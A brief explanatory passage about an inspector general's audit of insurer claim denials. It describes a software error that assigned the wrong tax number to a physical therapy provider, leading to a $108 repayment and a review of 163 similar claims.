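Re-review can still uncover faults that affect many items outside the sample. The inspector general also audited refusals to pay for care already given. One refusal happened because software had picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider. The insurer paid the $108 claim and reported that the same error might have affected 163 other claims.
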